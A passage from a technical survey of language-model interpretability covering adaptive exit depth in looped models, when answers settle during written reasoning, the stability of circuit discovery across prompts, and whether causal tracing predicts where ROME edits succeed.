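Ouro is close to the second case. In *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026) counted how many tokens stopped at each loop across all their benchmarks. Most stopped at loop 2 or 3, depending on the threshold, and almost none at loop 1. In the versions trained for long reasoning, a threshold of 0.3 stopped nearly all prompt tokens and about 80% of generated tokens at loop 2. Most tokens also stopped at the same loop as the previous token, and jumps of two or more loops were rare. If the gate responded to difficulty, the stopping loop would probably vary more, since a hard word often follows an easy one.

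Mishra and colleagues blame the training objective. Without an incentive to stop early, the gate learns to use all four loops every time. Ouro's developers therefore added a penalty that pulls each token's stopping probabilities towards an even spread of 0.25 per loop. With an exactly even spread, the running totals would be 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and a threshold of 0.3 would stop every token at loop 2, however hard it was. With a threshold of 0.5, a slight shift in the probabilities could move a token's stopping point from loop 2 to loop 3.

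Their remedy is to apply the penalty to the average over a batch of tokens instead:

$$\text{penalty} = \beta\,\text{KL}(\bar{\pi}\,\|\,\pi^{p}), \qquad \bar{\pi} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi_i.$$

KL measures how far one distribution is from another, $\pi^{p}$ is the target distribution, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose four tokens are each certain to stop, one at each loop. Their average is perfectly even, so the new penalty is zero, while the original penalty would be as large as possible for all four. Mishra and colleagues trained small models from scratch with this change and report that tokens then exited at widely varying depths according to the effort they needed. The overall mix of exit depths still follows a target that the developers chose, so only the assignment of particular tokens to particular depths can show how much of the text is hard.

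Huginn, another looped model, stops when its state barely changes from one loop to the next. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) found that Huginn performed well down to an average of about 8 loops, and Ouro down to about 2.5. The stopping rule again limits the distribution of loop counts, because Huginn can't stop before loop 3. The rule has to compare two states, and the scheduling system then needs one more loop.

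#### Does the gate choose the right inputs?

Mishra and colleagues tested the 2.6-billion-parameter reasoning version of Ouro on six benchmarks of maths, science and programming. It solved an average of 48.9% of problems when every token stopped at loop 2, and 58.5% when the gate set each token's exit, which raised the average to only 2.3 loops. The extra loops were useful, but this comparison doesn't show that the gate gave them to the tokens that needed more computation. Giving the same number of extra loops to random tokens might also have helped.

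*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) ran this kind of control for whole questions. One version of Ouro solved 38% of a set of questions with one loop and 84% with two. The study then assigned loops to questions either by the gate's output, averaged over the prompt, or at random, with the same number of questions at each depth. The gate did better in only one comparison, at 88% against 86.1%, a difference of about one question out of 50. A probe trained to predict how many loops a question needed did no better than the gate. The study notes that this doesn't contradict the gate's earlier success on the benchmark MMLU, where the gate chose a depth for each token and was compared with a fixed depth. A mix of depths can be better than one fixed depth even if the gate can't tell which questions are hard.

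Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, studied how exit depth relates to difficulty in a simpler setting, using small models trained on arithmetic expressions with up to ten operations. When the models were trained without a gate, with fixed weights on the errors at each of six loops, their intermediate states came to reflect the difficulty of the expression. Simple rules added after training, such as stopping when the top answer was probable enough, often matched or beat gates trained together with the model. Fitting new gates to frozen models suggested that the gates were not too simple for the task, and that training them together with the model had mainly made the intermediate states less useful. In Ouro, the gate was competitive with simple confidence rules but not always better.

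Other systems, such as Mixture-of-Recursions, use a router to assign each token a number of passes. If the router has a quota, such as sending the top quarter of tokens through another pass, the number of passes a token gets depends on the other tokens in the batch. The same token could then get one pass in a difficult text and three in an easy one. The number of passes therefore reflects the token's rank within the batch rather than how much computation its answer required.

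#### Confident exits and settled answers

When a model actually stops at an early layer, the exit settles the answer because no later layer can change the output. Whether the answer had already settled by then depends on what the skipped layers would have done. To find out for a particular input, one can run those layers and check whether the model's top answer ever changes.

Benchmark scores give a lower limit on how often exiting early changes a model's answer. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, Ouro-1.4B got 67.5% right with all four loops and 61.9% right when Mishra and colleagues let it exit early at a threshold of 0.3. So on at least 5.6% of questions, the full model was right and the early-exit version was wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.5 reduced the gap to 1.3 points. In both cases, more answers may have changed than the gap shows, because any questions that only the early-exit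 version got right would reduce it.

Early exit also affects the tokens that follow. Ouro's original code saved no computation because it ran all four loops even after a token had exited, in case later tokens needed its deeper states. Mishra and colleagues let later tokens use the state from the exit loop instead. At a threshold of 0.5, the 2.6-billion-parameter reasoning version then solved 62.3% of problems with an average of 2.83 loops per generated token, compared with 62.1% with all four. This suggests that later tokens could do without the missing states on average, but the similar scores don't show that the model solved the same problems in both cases.

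### Cutting written reasoning short

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning, or trace, before they answer. A longer trace takes more computation, so one can ask at which sentence of the trace the answer settled, as well as at which layer.

The usual test is forced answering. Researchers let the model finish its trace, cut the trace after some sentence, and add a marker that ends the reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is". They record the answer and its probability, and repeat this for every cut. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* that letting the model continue from each cut would show nothing if it always picks the most likely token, because it would write the same remaining text and reach the same answer every time.

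Forced answering shows what the model would answer if it had to stop, which may differ from what it is about to conclude. Probes avoid the interruption by reading the answer from the model's internal states while it writes. The useful information may be at any earlier token, so *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token so far. Probes that read only one token did little better than chance.

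#### Easy and hard questions

Boppana and colleagues compared both methods with a monitor, a separate language model that read the trace so far and judged whether it indicated a final answer. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on two sets of multiple-choice questions: a corrected version of MMLU, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which requires graduate-level science knowledge.

On MMLU, the probes and forced answers often matched the final answer from the start, while the monitor could identify it only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measure this pattern with the average difference between the slopes of the probe's and the monitor's accuracy curves, where zero means that the curves rise at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between the datasets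 was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227. The researchers call reasoning "performative" when a model keeps deliberating in writing after its answer can already be read with high confidence.

The easy questions varied, however. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces from DeepSeek-R1 (41%), the probe was at least 90% confident from start to finish. In one of the other traces, the question asked what a line of Python 3 code would print. The probe favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model went through the options. Around step 38, the trace mentioned the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. Stopping at 90% confidence would have returned the wrong answer.

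Such a rule can still work well on average. Boppana and colleagues kept 97% of DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on MMLU and saved 68% of the tokens by stopping at 95% confidence. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved half the tokens.

#### A jump within the trace

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, concluded that where a model settles its answer depends more on the model than on the difficulty of the question. They took three models' reasoning traces on four sets of maths, logic and science problems and cut them after every sentence. They define the commitment boundary as the sentence that raises the model's confidence most. It typically came after 13% to 23% of the trace in Gemma 4 and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b.

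Every trace has a largest increase, so the definition alone can't show that commitment is sudden. Two other results suggest that it often is, at least on the scale of probabilities. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The confidence values for single sentences also clustered near the starting and final levels, with few in between.

The two studies disagree partly because they kept different traces. Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace where the model could answer correctly without reasoning, or where reasoning raised its confidence in the right answer by less than 0.5. These filters remove many of the easy questions on which Boppana and colleagues found an answer present from the start. Reasoning helped on all the questions that remain, and among these, difficulty may well have less effect on where the boundary falls.

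Text after the boundary also affected the answer, but less than text before it. Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on contest problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 95% of cases, compared with 61% when they changed the same share before it. When they changed half the numbers, the figures were 72% and 27%. The two tests aren't quite equal, because the model could still read the intact first part when the later numbers were changed, but had only the damaged first part when the earlier numbers were changed.

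#### An average that fits neither group

Here is an invented set of traces, half from easy questions and half from hard ones:

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the trace | 200 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
| Answer settles at | token 20 | token 1,600 |
| Share of the trace | 10% | 80% |

The average commitment point is 45% of the trace, but no trace settles near it. At that point, an easy trace is at token 90, 70 tokens after its answer settled. A hard trace is at token 900 and needs another 700 tokens to settle. Cutting every trace at 45% would save 55% of all tokens but stop every hard trace before its answer settled. Stopping each trace at its own commitment point would save only 26%, but every answer would have settled.

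Averaging token positions instead of shares gives token 810, which is past the end of every easy trace. Pooling all the tokens puts 74% of them before commitment, because the hard traces are ten times as long as the easy ones. All three figures are correct averages of the same data, so anyone reporting that models settle "about halfway through" their reasoning should specify which average they used.

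Real traces vary enough that choosing a stopping point for each one helps. Scalena and colleagues compared probes that did this with cuts at fixed shares of each trace's length, and the probes gave a better trade-off between accuracy and length on all four sets of problems. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fixed cuts lowered accuracy from 80% to 57%, while one version of the probe rule kept 98% of the full accuracy and saved 26% of the tokens. The probes were less reliable at finding the exact boundary sentence. For gpt-oss-20b on the same problems, they fired at the boundary in 27% of traces and within two sentences after it in 92%.

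### Available answers and stable answers

A model may be able to give its final answer early in a trace and then lose it again. Zhang and colleagues therefore require stability in their definition of commitment. They asked Qwen3-4B whether the sum of four numbers was even, and had it fill in five lines that ended with "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no". At each token before the verdict, they computed

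$$\Delta = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no}),$$

where each probability is that of the complete final answer. The model commits at the first token where $\Delta$ favours its eventual answer by at least 2, which corresponds to 88% confidence, and after which the preference never changes sides. This is like prediction depth, with tokens in place of layers and an added margin.

On 96 such questions, commitment came an average of 17.4 tokens before the verdict, but the median was only 10, so a minority of early commitments raised the mean. In a stricter repeat, the average for this task was 3.5 tokens. Such a short lead may not be evidence of much hidden reasoning, because in the original layout the line before the verdict already shows whether the sum is even or odd.

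The preference changed sides about four times per response, so early confidence was a poor guide to the final answer. Zhang and colleagues tried a rule that stopped as soon as $\Delta$ had reached 2 in either direction and had kept the same sign for three tokens. It stopped almost immediately, on average 42.9 tokens before a verdict that came at token 43, and matched the final answer only 52% of the time. On a different task, comparing two sums, the same rule was right 95% of the time. In the stricter repeat, tuned rules that also waited for a set share of the response were right on 89% to 100% of new questions. Those responses all followed a fixed layout, so the rules may not carry over to free text.

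Zhang and colleagues' measure tracks the model's own answer, whether or not it is correct. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) instead examines when the correct answer becomes stable. Dalton collected traces from three training stages of Olmo-3-7B on 77 addition problems with four or six digits, then cut each trace at successive points and had all three versions of the model answer from each partial trace.

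Among traces that ended correctly, the models could often give the right sum before any reasoning. Their accuracy then fell sharply after the first few steps and recovered only near the end. Here is the share of cases in which the answer was right at a given point and at every later one, as a range over the combinations of trace, model and problem length:

| Point in the trace | Share with a stable right answer |
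|---|---|
| Halfway | 0% to 18.8% |
| 80% | 0% to 44.4% |
| End | 40.0% to 84.4% |

These shares also include traces that ended in a wrong answer, which is partly why they stay well below 100% at the end. Dalton warns that the early fall doesn't mean the model erased a known answer. A trace cut in the middle of a sum ends with partial results, so the model may give an intermediate number as its forced answer even though it could still work out the total. Part of the instability may therefore come from the interruption.

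In another experiment, Dalton used complete reasoning traces from ten problems. The earliest of the three versions and the final version both got these sums right without reasoning, but the earliest version got them wrong when it wrote out its reasoning. When Dalton gave both versions the wrong trace up to its final answer, the earliest version repeated the error on all ten problems and the final version on seven. The written reasoning usually overrode the right answer that both versions could give without it.

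## Causal maps drawn for single prompts and for whole tasks

Exit layers and forced answers show when a model has an answer, but not which of its parts produced it. To find those parts, researchers look for a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that reproduces most of its behaviour on a task. They usually draw one circuit for a whole dataset by averaging over prompts. Like a mean settling layer, this circuit may not describe how the model handles a particular prompt.

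### How researchers find a circuit

Circuit discovery treats a model as a network of attention heads and multilayer perceptrons. Each component can read what earlier ones have written to the residual stream, and each of these links is called an edge. GPT-2 Small has on the order of 10,000 edges and Llama-3.1-8B has about a million. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes the usual procedure.

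For each prompt, the researcher chooses a counterfactual prompt with a different answer. An edge's score is the change in the model's output when that edge alone carries its value from the counterfactual run. This is activation patching applied to a connection. Testing every edge separately takes too many runs in a large model, so most studies estimate the scores from the model's gradients:

$$s(e,x) \approx (a'_e - a_e)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_e}.$$

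Here $a_e$ is the value edge $e$ carries on prompt $x$, $a'_e$ is the value it carries on the counterfactual prompt, and $m$ is the model's preference for the right answer, usually a difference between two logits. A common refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. The researcher then averages each edge's scores over all prompts and keeps the highest-scoring ones, such as the top 5%.

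To check the circuit, the researcher leaves its edges intact and gives every other edge its counterfactual value. Faithfulness is the share of the model's behaviour that survives:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $C$ is the circuit, $G$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with no edge intact. If the full model prefers the right answer by 4 logits, the empty circuit by −1 and the circuit by 3, its faithfulness is 4/5, or 0.8, a common target. A circuit can score above 1 if it does better than the full model, and below 0 if it does worse than the empty circuit.

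The averaging step can join edges that no prompt uses together and drop edges that some prompts need. Here are invented scores for 100 prompts of three kinds:

| Edge | 60 prompts | 30 prompts | 10 prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| b | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 |
| c | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.24 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| e | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

Keeping the top four edges gives a circuit of a, b, c and e. No prompt uses both b and c. The circuit also lacks d, the most important edge on ten prompts. If the circuit worked perfectly on the other 90 prompts and not at all on these ten, its faithfulness could still be 0.9.

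### How much the scores vary

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much an edge's score varies between prompts of the same task. In GPT-2 Small, they patched every edge on every prompt instead of estimating the scores from gradients. The standard deviation of an edge's score was often close to half its mean. If such scores were normally distributed, about a third of prompts would have a score more than 50% above or below the mean. With gradient estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

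The variation in the exact scores isn't measurement error, but part of it may come from the choice of counterfactual prompts.

Méloux and colleagues then resampled each dataset 100 times and extracted a circuit from each sample. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. The average over three models and three tasks was 0.56, so two circuits of equal size would share 72% of their edges. Overlap rose to about 0.8 when they paraphrased the prompts or generated new ones of the same kind. They tentatively suggest 0.8 under resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and their average falls below it. The choice of method can matter even more. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one combination of settings gave a circuit whose overlap with the most typical one was 0.09.

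Circuits can share a stable core even when their overlap is low, because the index counts all edges equally. Suppose 700 edges appear in every circuit and another 600 borderline edges each have an even chance of appearing. Two circuits of 1,000 edges would then overlap by about 0.74, although 70% of each never changes. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and they also acknowledge that they computed exact scores for only one small model.

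### One circuit for two tasks

Rai and colleagues tested whether faithfulness would reveal that a circuit combines different mechanisms. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct additions such as "10 + 50 =" and an entity-binding task, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the object in one of them. They extracted a circuit from each task alone and one from an even mixture, always keeping the top 5% of edges, and tested each on new prompts:

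| Circuit extracted from | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An even mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for addition and entity binding each fail on the other task, so the model appears to handle the two tasks differently. Yet the circuit found on a mix of both tasks does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. The mixed circuit is largely a combination of the other two, but its faithfulness alone is not enough to show this.

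A single task can contain several mechanisms. For each of four tasks, Rai and colleagues wrote variants that differed in complexity, grammar or subject matter. They extracted a circuit from each variant and tested it on the task's other variants. They counted a failure only if the circuit performed worse than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise in the test prompts could explain. Of 136 pairs of variants across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither.

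These totals depend heavily on entity binding, which supplied 101 of the pairs, 70 of which transferred only one way. Among the other 35 pairs, 15 transferred both ways, 16 one way and 4 neither way. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence, all nine pairs transferred both ways, so a change in the prompt's form doesn't always change the mechanism.

For entity binding, the circuit seems to change gradually with the position of the object in the list. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits for neighbouring positions overlapped by 0.60 to 0.76, and those for the first and eighth by 0.41. Any boundary dividing these prompts into two mechanisms would be arbitrary.

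The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. The median overlap between their two circuits was 0.45, compared with about 0.55 in each of the other two groups. Overlap therefore couldn't distinguish circuits that work on both variants from circuits that work on only one.

#### Grouping prompts before averaging

As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before averaging. They score every edge on each prompt and keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total. They then compress each prompt's pattern of edges to 20 numbers, cluster the prompts with a standard algorithm, and extract a circuit from each cluster. The clustering doesn't use the prompts' task or variant labels.

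They tested the method on mixtures of known composition, checking first which prompts were grouped together and then how faithful each cluster's circuit was on every new prompt. For comparison, they split the same data into random groups. When the data contained two tasks, each cluster contained prompts from only one, and its circuit worked on that task and mostly failed on the other. The circuits from random groups worked moderately well on everything.

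The results within a task are weaker. For the seven pairs that had failed in both directions, 87% to 100% of prompts fell into a cluster dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. But the clusters' circuits clearly divided the variants in only four of the seven pairs, and random splits did so in two. For the other pairs, clustering gave no consistent improvement over random groups. Rai and colleagues also set the number of clusters in these tests to the known number of variants, which a researcher with an unlabelled dataset wouldn't know. They treat the clusters as hypotheses about mechanisms, and this evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

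### Different circuits that do the same work

Differences between circuits can also come from the extraction process. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this with a copying task in five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The prompt lists five words, a target word and ten other words, then repeats the first five, and the model has to supply the target. The task stays the same whether the words are common or rare. The study extracted three circuits per model for each of four word-frequency bands and a mixed condition, 75 in total.

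It used ACDC, an algorithm that tests edges one at a time and removes those that hardly affect the model's output. In every model, circuits from different frequency bands overlapped less than circuits from the same band, but the difference was small. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.37 for two circuits from different bands and 0.39 for two from the same band.

The edges shared by all five conditions reproduced 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and 14% in the largest. Adding the edges that appeared in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model but the smallest, which often got the task wrong. Edges that appeared in only one condition did nothing on their own. When added to the shared edges, they helped the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as they helped the condition they came from. Only about 1% of these single-condition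 edges recurred in all three extractions.

The likely explanation is redundancy. If either of two routes can do a job, removing one does little harm, so ACDC drops one and keeps the other. Small differences between the prompts can then determine which one it drops. A test that didn't depend on the extracted circuits supported this conclusion. In the four larger models, the study replaced the final token's state on one prompt with the state from a prompt in another frequency band. At the most effective layer, the model then gave the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

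#### Checking that the method can find a real difference

Finding no difference means little unless the method can detect one, so the study trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt indicates which rule applies. Under one rule the model copies a word from the prompt, and under the other it answers from a table memorised in training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, removing attention heads impaired copying but not the memorised answers, while removing multilayer perceptrons did the reverse. These tests, done before any circuits were extracted, showed that the six models used different parts for the two rules.

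The same procedure detected the difference in all six models:

| | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Benefit carried over to other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying in Pythia-1.4B, by word frequency | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% |
| Small models, by rule | 0.79 | 0.21 | −6% |

The last column shows how much the edges specific to one condition help other conditions, relative to how much they help their own. The −6% means these edges did not help the other rule.

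This control is convincing for a clear-cut case, but according to the study, its models are small and artificial. The procedure might miss competing mechanisms that arise in ordinary training. It might also miss a band-specific advantage smaller than 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model. Each edge was either included or excluded for the whole prompt, so the procedure could not show whether two conditions used the same edge at different tokens. The results cover one family of models, and only the main tests were repeated on a second task, choosing between "is" and "are". In that task, edges specific to one frequency band also helped the other bands 94% to 99% as much as their own.

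### When a different map means a different mechanism

Together, these studies suggest that different maps for two prompts are evidence of different mechanisms only if the maps fail to transfer between the prompts and repeated extractions for the same prompt agree. If the maps transfer, the model can use either route for both prompts. If repeated extractions for the same prompt differ as much as extractions for different prompts, the difference between the maps may come from the extraction method.

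Each circuit in the test must work on the prompts it came from, or its failure on other prompts shows nothing. The tester must also leave intact only the edges in the circuit. Many studies instead leave intact every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, which restores connections that the algorithm had removed. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised the apparent accuracy of the common core by 85 percentage points, and it could make two different circuits both seem to work on every prompt.

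Transfer in only one direction can have several explanations. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words achieved 92% accuracy on more common words, while circuits for more common words achieved 72% on rarer ones. The rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the others' edges, so the gap doesn't require a second mechanism. Size doesn't explain the 86 one-way pairs that Rai and colleagues found, because they kept the same share of edges in every circuit. They point out that one variant's mechanism may include the other's, or the two may partly overlap.

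The seven cases in which their circuits failed to transfer in either direction satisfy the transfer half of the test. The other half would require extracting each variant's circuit several times, using new prompts each time. Rai and colleagues resampled the test prompts to set their noise threshold, but this measures uncertainty in a circuit's score, not in which edges it contains.

### Circuits for single prompts

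A circuit for a single prompt depends on one set of scores, with no other prompts to average over. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoid one source of variation with ACC++, which needs no counterfactual prompt. The method starts from the components that directly affect the answer. For each attention head, it finds which earlier components wrote the information that made the head attend to a particular token, and in which direction of the residual stream. It then repeats the process for those earlier components. The resulting circuit records which components each edge connects and what passes along it.

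Researchers tested GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", where the answer is "Mary". They traced a circuit for every prompt that a model completed correctly and grouped the circuits by how much they overlapped. The circuits formed two clusters in GPT-2 Small, according to which of the two names came first, and many small clusters in Pythia-160M, according to wording. Averaging over the same prompts would therefore combine two kinds of circuit in GPT-2 Small and many kinds in Pythia-160M.

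Franco and colleagues summarise each cluster by the circuit with the smallest average distance to the rest. This circuit always comes from a real prompt, unlike an average. In GPT-2, both representative circuits used the same attention head in layer 9 to move the answer to the end of the prompt, but the head received different information in each. If the name to be copied came second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads marked "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. If it came first, the head relied on more general cues about repeated structure.

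Two circuits can therefore share a component that does its job differently in each. Comparing lists of components could mislead here, as it could with the Pythia copying circuits, which had different edges but did the same job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* points out that Franco and colleagues didn't test whether the circuits transfer between clusters, so the evidence for different mechanisms is still incomplete. A language model wrote the descriptions of the signals, and only 63% of the GPT-2 descriptions passed a test of whether they were better than chance. Franco and colleagues call these interpretations suggestive.

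#### Pooling rewordings of one question

Averaging over several wordings of a question keeps the circuit specific to that question while reducing the influence of its phrasing. *Query Circuits* (2025) uses nine paraphrases to help search for a circuit for one prompt. For sums, it changes the order of the numbers, and for exam questions, a language model rewrites the text. One of the paper's simple baselines averages each edge's score over the original prompt and its paraphrases.

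A plain average treats an edge that matters a little in every wording like one that matters a lot in a single wording. Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, offer a way to separate them. Their method edits one fact in a model, for instance so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and looks for features whose role changes. The features are patterns that a separately trained network finds in the model's activity. To pool $m$ rewordings of a fact, they compute

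$$\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{p=1}^{m}\Phi(p)^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},$$

where $\Phi(p)$ is the feature's score in wording $p$, scaled so that wordings are comparable. Here are two invented features:

| Scores in four wordings | $\rho = \tfrac12$ | Plain average | $\rho = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 |

A setting of ½ favours features that recur across wordings, and a setting of 2 favours features with a strong effect in any single wording. The tool adds up each feature's scores over all tokens because rewording a fact changes the positions of its words. It also discards features whose activity rises in some wordings and falls in others, so opposite changes can't cancel out. This would remove a feature that works differently in two wordings, so the pooled map can't show whether wording changes the mechanism. Friedman and Song released the tool but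 didn't evaluate it.

### How much a prompt uses a shared circuit

A researcher can also keep one circuit for the whole task and measure how much each prompt uses it. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) did this with 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in 13 models. They wrote each problem in numerals and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87% with numerals, 36% in English, 18% in Spanish and 7% in Italian.

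A model's numeric circuit is defined as the 1% of units in its multilayer perceptrons with the highest average scores on problems written in numerals. The loading of a problem written in words is the sum of those same units' scores on that problem. The scores measure what drives the model's own answer, right or wrong, so calculating the loading doesn't require the correct answer.

Models more often solved problems with a higher loading. In English, the correlation was significant in 12 of the 13 models, with a median of 0.38 (about 14% of the variance). Accuracy was near zero at low loadings and higher but uncertain at high loadings, so a low loading predicts failure better than a high one predicts success. A model that doesn't use its numeric circuit on a problem almost always gets it wrong, but one that does can still fail for other reasons.

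The loading also isn't the best available predictor of correctness. In Llama-3.1-8B, it explained 11.0% of the variance in correctness on English problems, about as much as the model's uncertainty about its next token (11.9%). On Spanish problems, uncertainty explained 20.4% and the loading 5.3%. The loading still added some information in all three languages, and it did at least as well as two probes trained to predict correctness.

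This approach scores each prompt without drawing a new map for it, so it avoids the instability of single-prompt circuits. However, it shows only whether the model uses the known circuit on a prompt, not what it does otherwise. De Varda and colleagues caution that the same units may carry out different procedures, as Franco and colleagues found for the attention head in GPT-2.

### What circuits imply about layers

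An averaged circuit can misrepresent which layers the model uses to compute an answer. If half the prompts use a mechanism in layers 8 to 12 and half use one in layers 20 to 24, their joint circuit covers both ranges and can be faithful to every prompt. But the model uses only one of these ranges for each answer, rather than working from layer 8 through layer 24. Grouping the prompts first would reveal the two shorter ranges.

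Even if two prompts share a mechanism, they may settle at different layers. In the Pythia models, readouts settled later for rare words than for common ones, although *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found no sign of separate mechanisms. The extracted circuits had nearly the same timing as the full models, so the delay didn't come from the extraction. Late settling is therefore not evidence that the model solved the prompt in a different way.

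The transfer test also works for layers. Suppose patching has its largest effect at layer 12 for one prompt and at layer 20 for another. Before concluding that the model settles the two answers at different layers, one should repeat each measurement with other counterfactual prompts and patch each prompt at the other's layer. If patching at layer 12 works almost as well as at layer 20 on both prompts, the two peaks may differ only by chance. If each layer works only for its own prompt, with every counterfactual, the prompts do differ. Causal tracing also averages patching effects over prompts, so its peak needs the same check before it can support a claim about any single prompt.

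## Choosing the layer for an edit or a steering vector

Researchers have used causal tracing to decide which layer to change when they want a model to give a different answer, on the reasoning that they should change the layer where the model holds the answer. If answers to different prompts settle at different layers, choosing a layer for each prompt should work even better than using one layer for all of them.

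Two common ways to change a model's answer are to edit its weights, which makes the change permanent, and to add a direction, called a steering vector, to the residual stream while the model runs. Tracing a single fact has proved almost useless for choosing which layer to edit. The best layer for steering varies from input to input, but it need not be the layer where the answer settles.

### Causal tracing and the ROME edit

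Causal tracing is the form of patching that restores clean states in a run corrupted with noise. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 92.3%. Adding noise to the vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", lowers this to 0.1%. The tracing effect of a state is the share of the lost probability recovered by restoring it. If the probability rises to 46%, the effect is about 0.5. Hase and colleagues restored the outputs of the multilayer perceptrons in five neighbouring layers at a time, and kept the largest effect over all tokens at each layer.

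Kevin Meng and colleagues, who introduced causal tracing in 2022, found that the effects were largest on average in early to middle layers, at the last token of the subject. They designed an editing method, ROME, to act there. In a multilayer perceptron, one matrix produces a pattern of activity $k$ for each token, and a second matrix $W$ turns this pattern into the output $Wk$. ROME first searches for an output $v^*$ that would make the model give the new answer. It then changes the second matrix to

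$$W' = W + (v^* - Wk)\,u^\top, \qquad u^\top k = 1.$$

For the edited subject, the new output is exactly $v^*$. For another subject with pattern $k'$, the output changes in proportion to $u^\top k'$, and ROME sets $u$ to keep this change small for typical text. By default, ROME edits layer 6 of the 28-layer GPT-J because of the averaged tracing results.

### A fact's trace and the success of its edit

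To test whether tracing also works for single facts, Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. The peaks were spread over many layers. ROME and a related method usually edit within layers 4 to 9, but many facts peaked at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. The positions depend partly on how many layers the experimenter restores at once. Restoring ten makes the peaks cluster at layer 5, and restoring fewer moves them towards layer 1.

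The researchers then edited the model to give a new, false answer for each fact, making the edit separately at nine layers. They measured success by the rewrite score, the gain in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible gain. An edit that raises that probability from 1% to 97% scores 0.96/0.99, or 0.97.

Tracing did not show where to edit a fact. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect at a layer and the success of an edit there was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero at most other layers. In a regression over all facts and layers, the edit layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding each fact's tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

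#### How much variance was left to explain

These two percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. The reported prediction errors imply a total variance of about 0.10. If eight layers scored 0.98 and the ninth scored 0, the differences between layers alone would produce a variance of 0.095. The 94.7% therefore seems to show mainly that edits fail at the last layer. They probably fail there because ROME acts at the subject, and no later attention step can carry the change to the end of the prompt.

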